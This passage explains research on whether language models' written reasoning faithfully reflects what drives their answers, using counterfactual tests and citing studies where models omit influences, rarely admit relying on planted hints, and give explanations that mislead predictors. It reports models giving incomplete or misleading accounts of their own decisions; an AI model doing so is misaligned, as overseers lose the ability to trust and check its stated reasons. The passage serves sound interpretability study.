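To find a cause, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes. The assistant in the repair-shop example said it would wait because eight months of savings is not much. Ruth could change the savings to five years and ask again several times. If the advice stays the same, the shortage of money probably did not decide it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) runs such experiments on ordinary prompts and gives examples in which the model's reasoning omits important parts of its decision.

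Models sometimes acknowledge what influenced them. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, models acknowledged in most of the reasoning they wrote under an influence that it had shaped their decision. But *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models admitted relying on a planted hint less than 20% of the time. Researchers therefore can't assume that the rate of acknowledgement found in one setting will hold in another.

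Stated reasons can still help predict a model's answers even if they are incomplete as explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predicted a model's answers to related questions better after reading its explanation. However, about 7% of explanations from leading models and 15% of those from two small models misled every predictor. On the paper's measure, explanations improved prediction by 42.8% for questions about diabetes data, but by only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.
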